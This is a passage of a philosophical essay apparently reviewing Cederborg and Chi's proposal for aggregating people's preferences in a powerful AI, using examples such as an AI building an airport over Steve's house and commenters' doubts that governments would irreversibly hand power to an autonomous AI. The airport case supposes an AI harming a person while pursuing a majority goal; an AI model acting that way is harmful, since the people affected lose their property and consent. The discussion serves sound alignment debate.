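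Like Sen's liberal paradox, this example sets a person's control over his own life against what other people want for him. The proposal is closer to consent than the Pareto test is, because it gives Dave a say instead of a guaranteed level of utility. But a say over the AI's preferences is not permission for what it does. Suppose the AI builds an airport where Steve's house stands, because millions of people want to fly. They may have no preferences about Steve, so the rule would give him nothing to object to, and he would still lose his house.

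It is also hard to say which preferences are about a person. Cederborg admits that there are many borderline cases, but thinks the clear ones are enough to reject some proposals. Gregg's preference may be one of the borderline cases. He can say that it is about the AI, since he wants no unethical AI to be in charge. If we say that it is really about Dave, many ordinary preferences become suspect too. A woman's wish that Steve not attack her is partly about Steve, and he may not approve of counting it. We could reply that it is about her as well, but then both of them have a say, and someone has to decide whose say matters more.

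The rule doesn't help with the temples either, because both people's preferences are about stones. If the AI must still be a Pareto improvement judged by each person's own preferences, their disagreement rules it out as before.

Other objections concern building an AI that acts on its own for all of humanity. One commenter on Cederborg and Chi's post suggested extrapolating the wishes of a small group whose members want everyone's values satisfied. That avoids a parliament of billions, but leaves everyone else dependent on the group's goodwill. Another commenter doubted that governments and armed forces would irreversibly hand over power to an AI, or accept a goal that compromised their own values. A third argued that nobody should build such an AI, and that people should keep powerful systems in secure laboratories and use them only for research. Cederborg replied that studying the possible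 goals would be useful even then, because finding a serious flaw in one could persuade the people pursuing it to stop.
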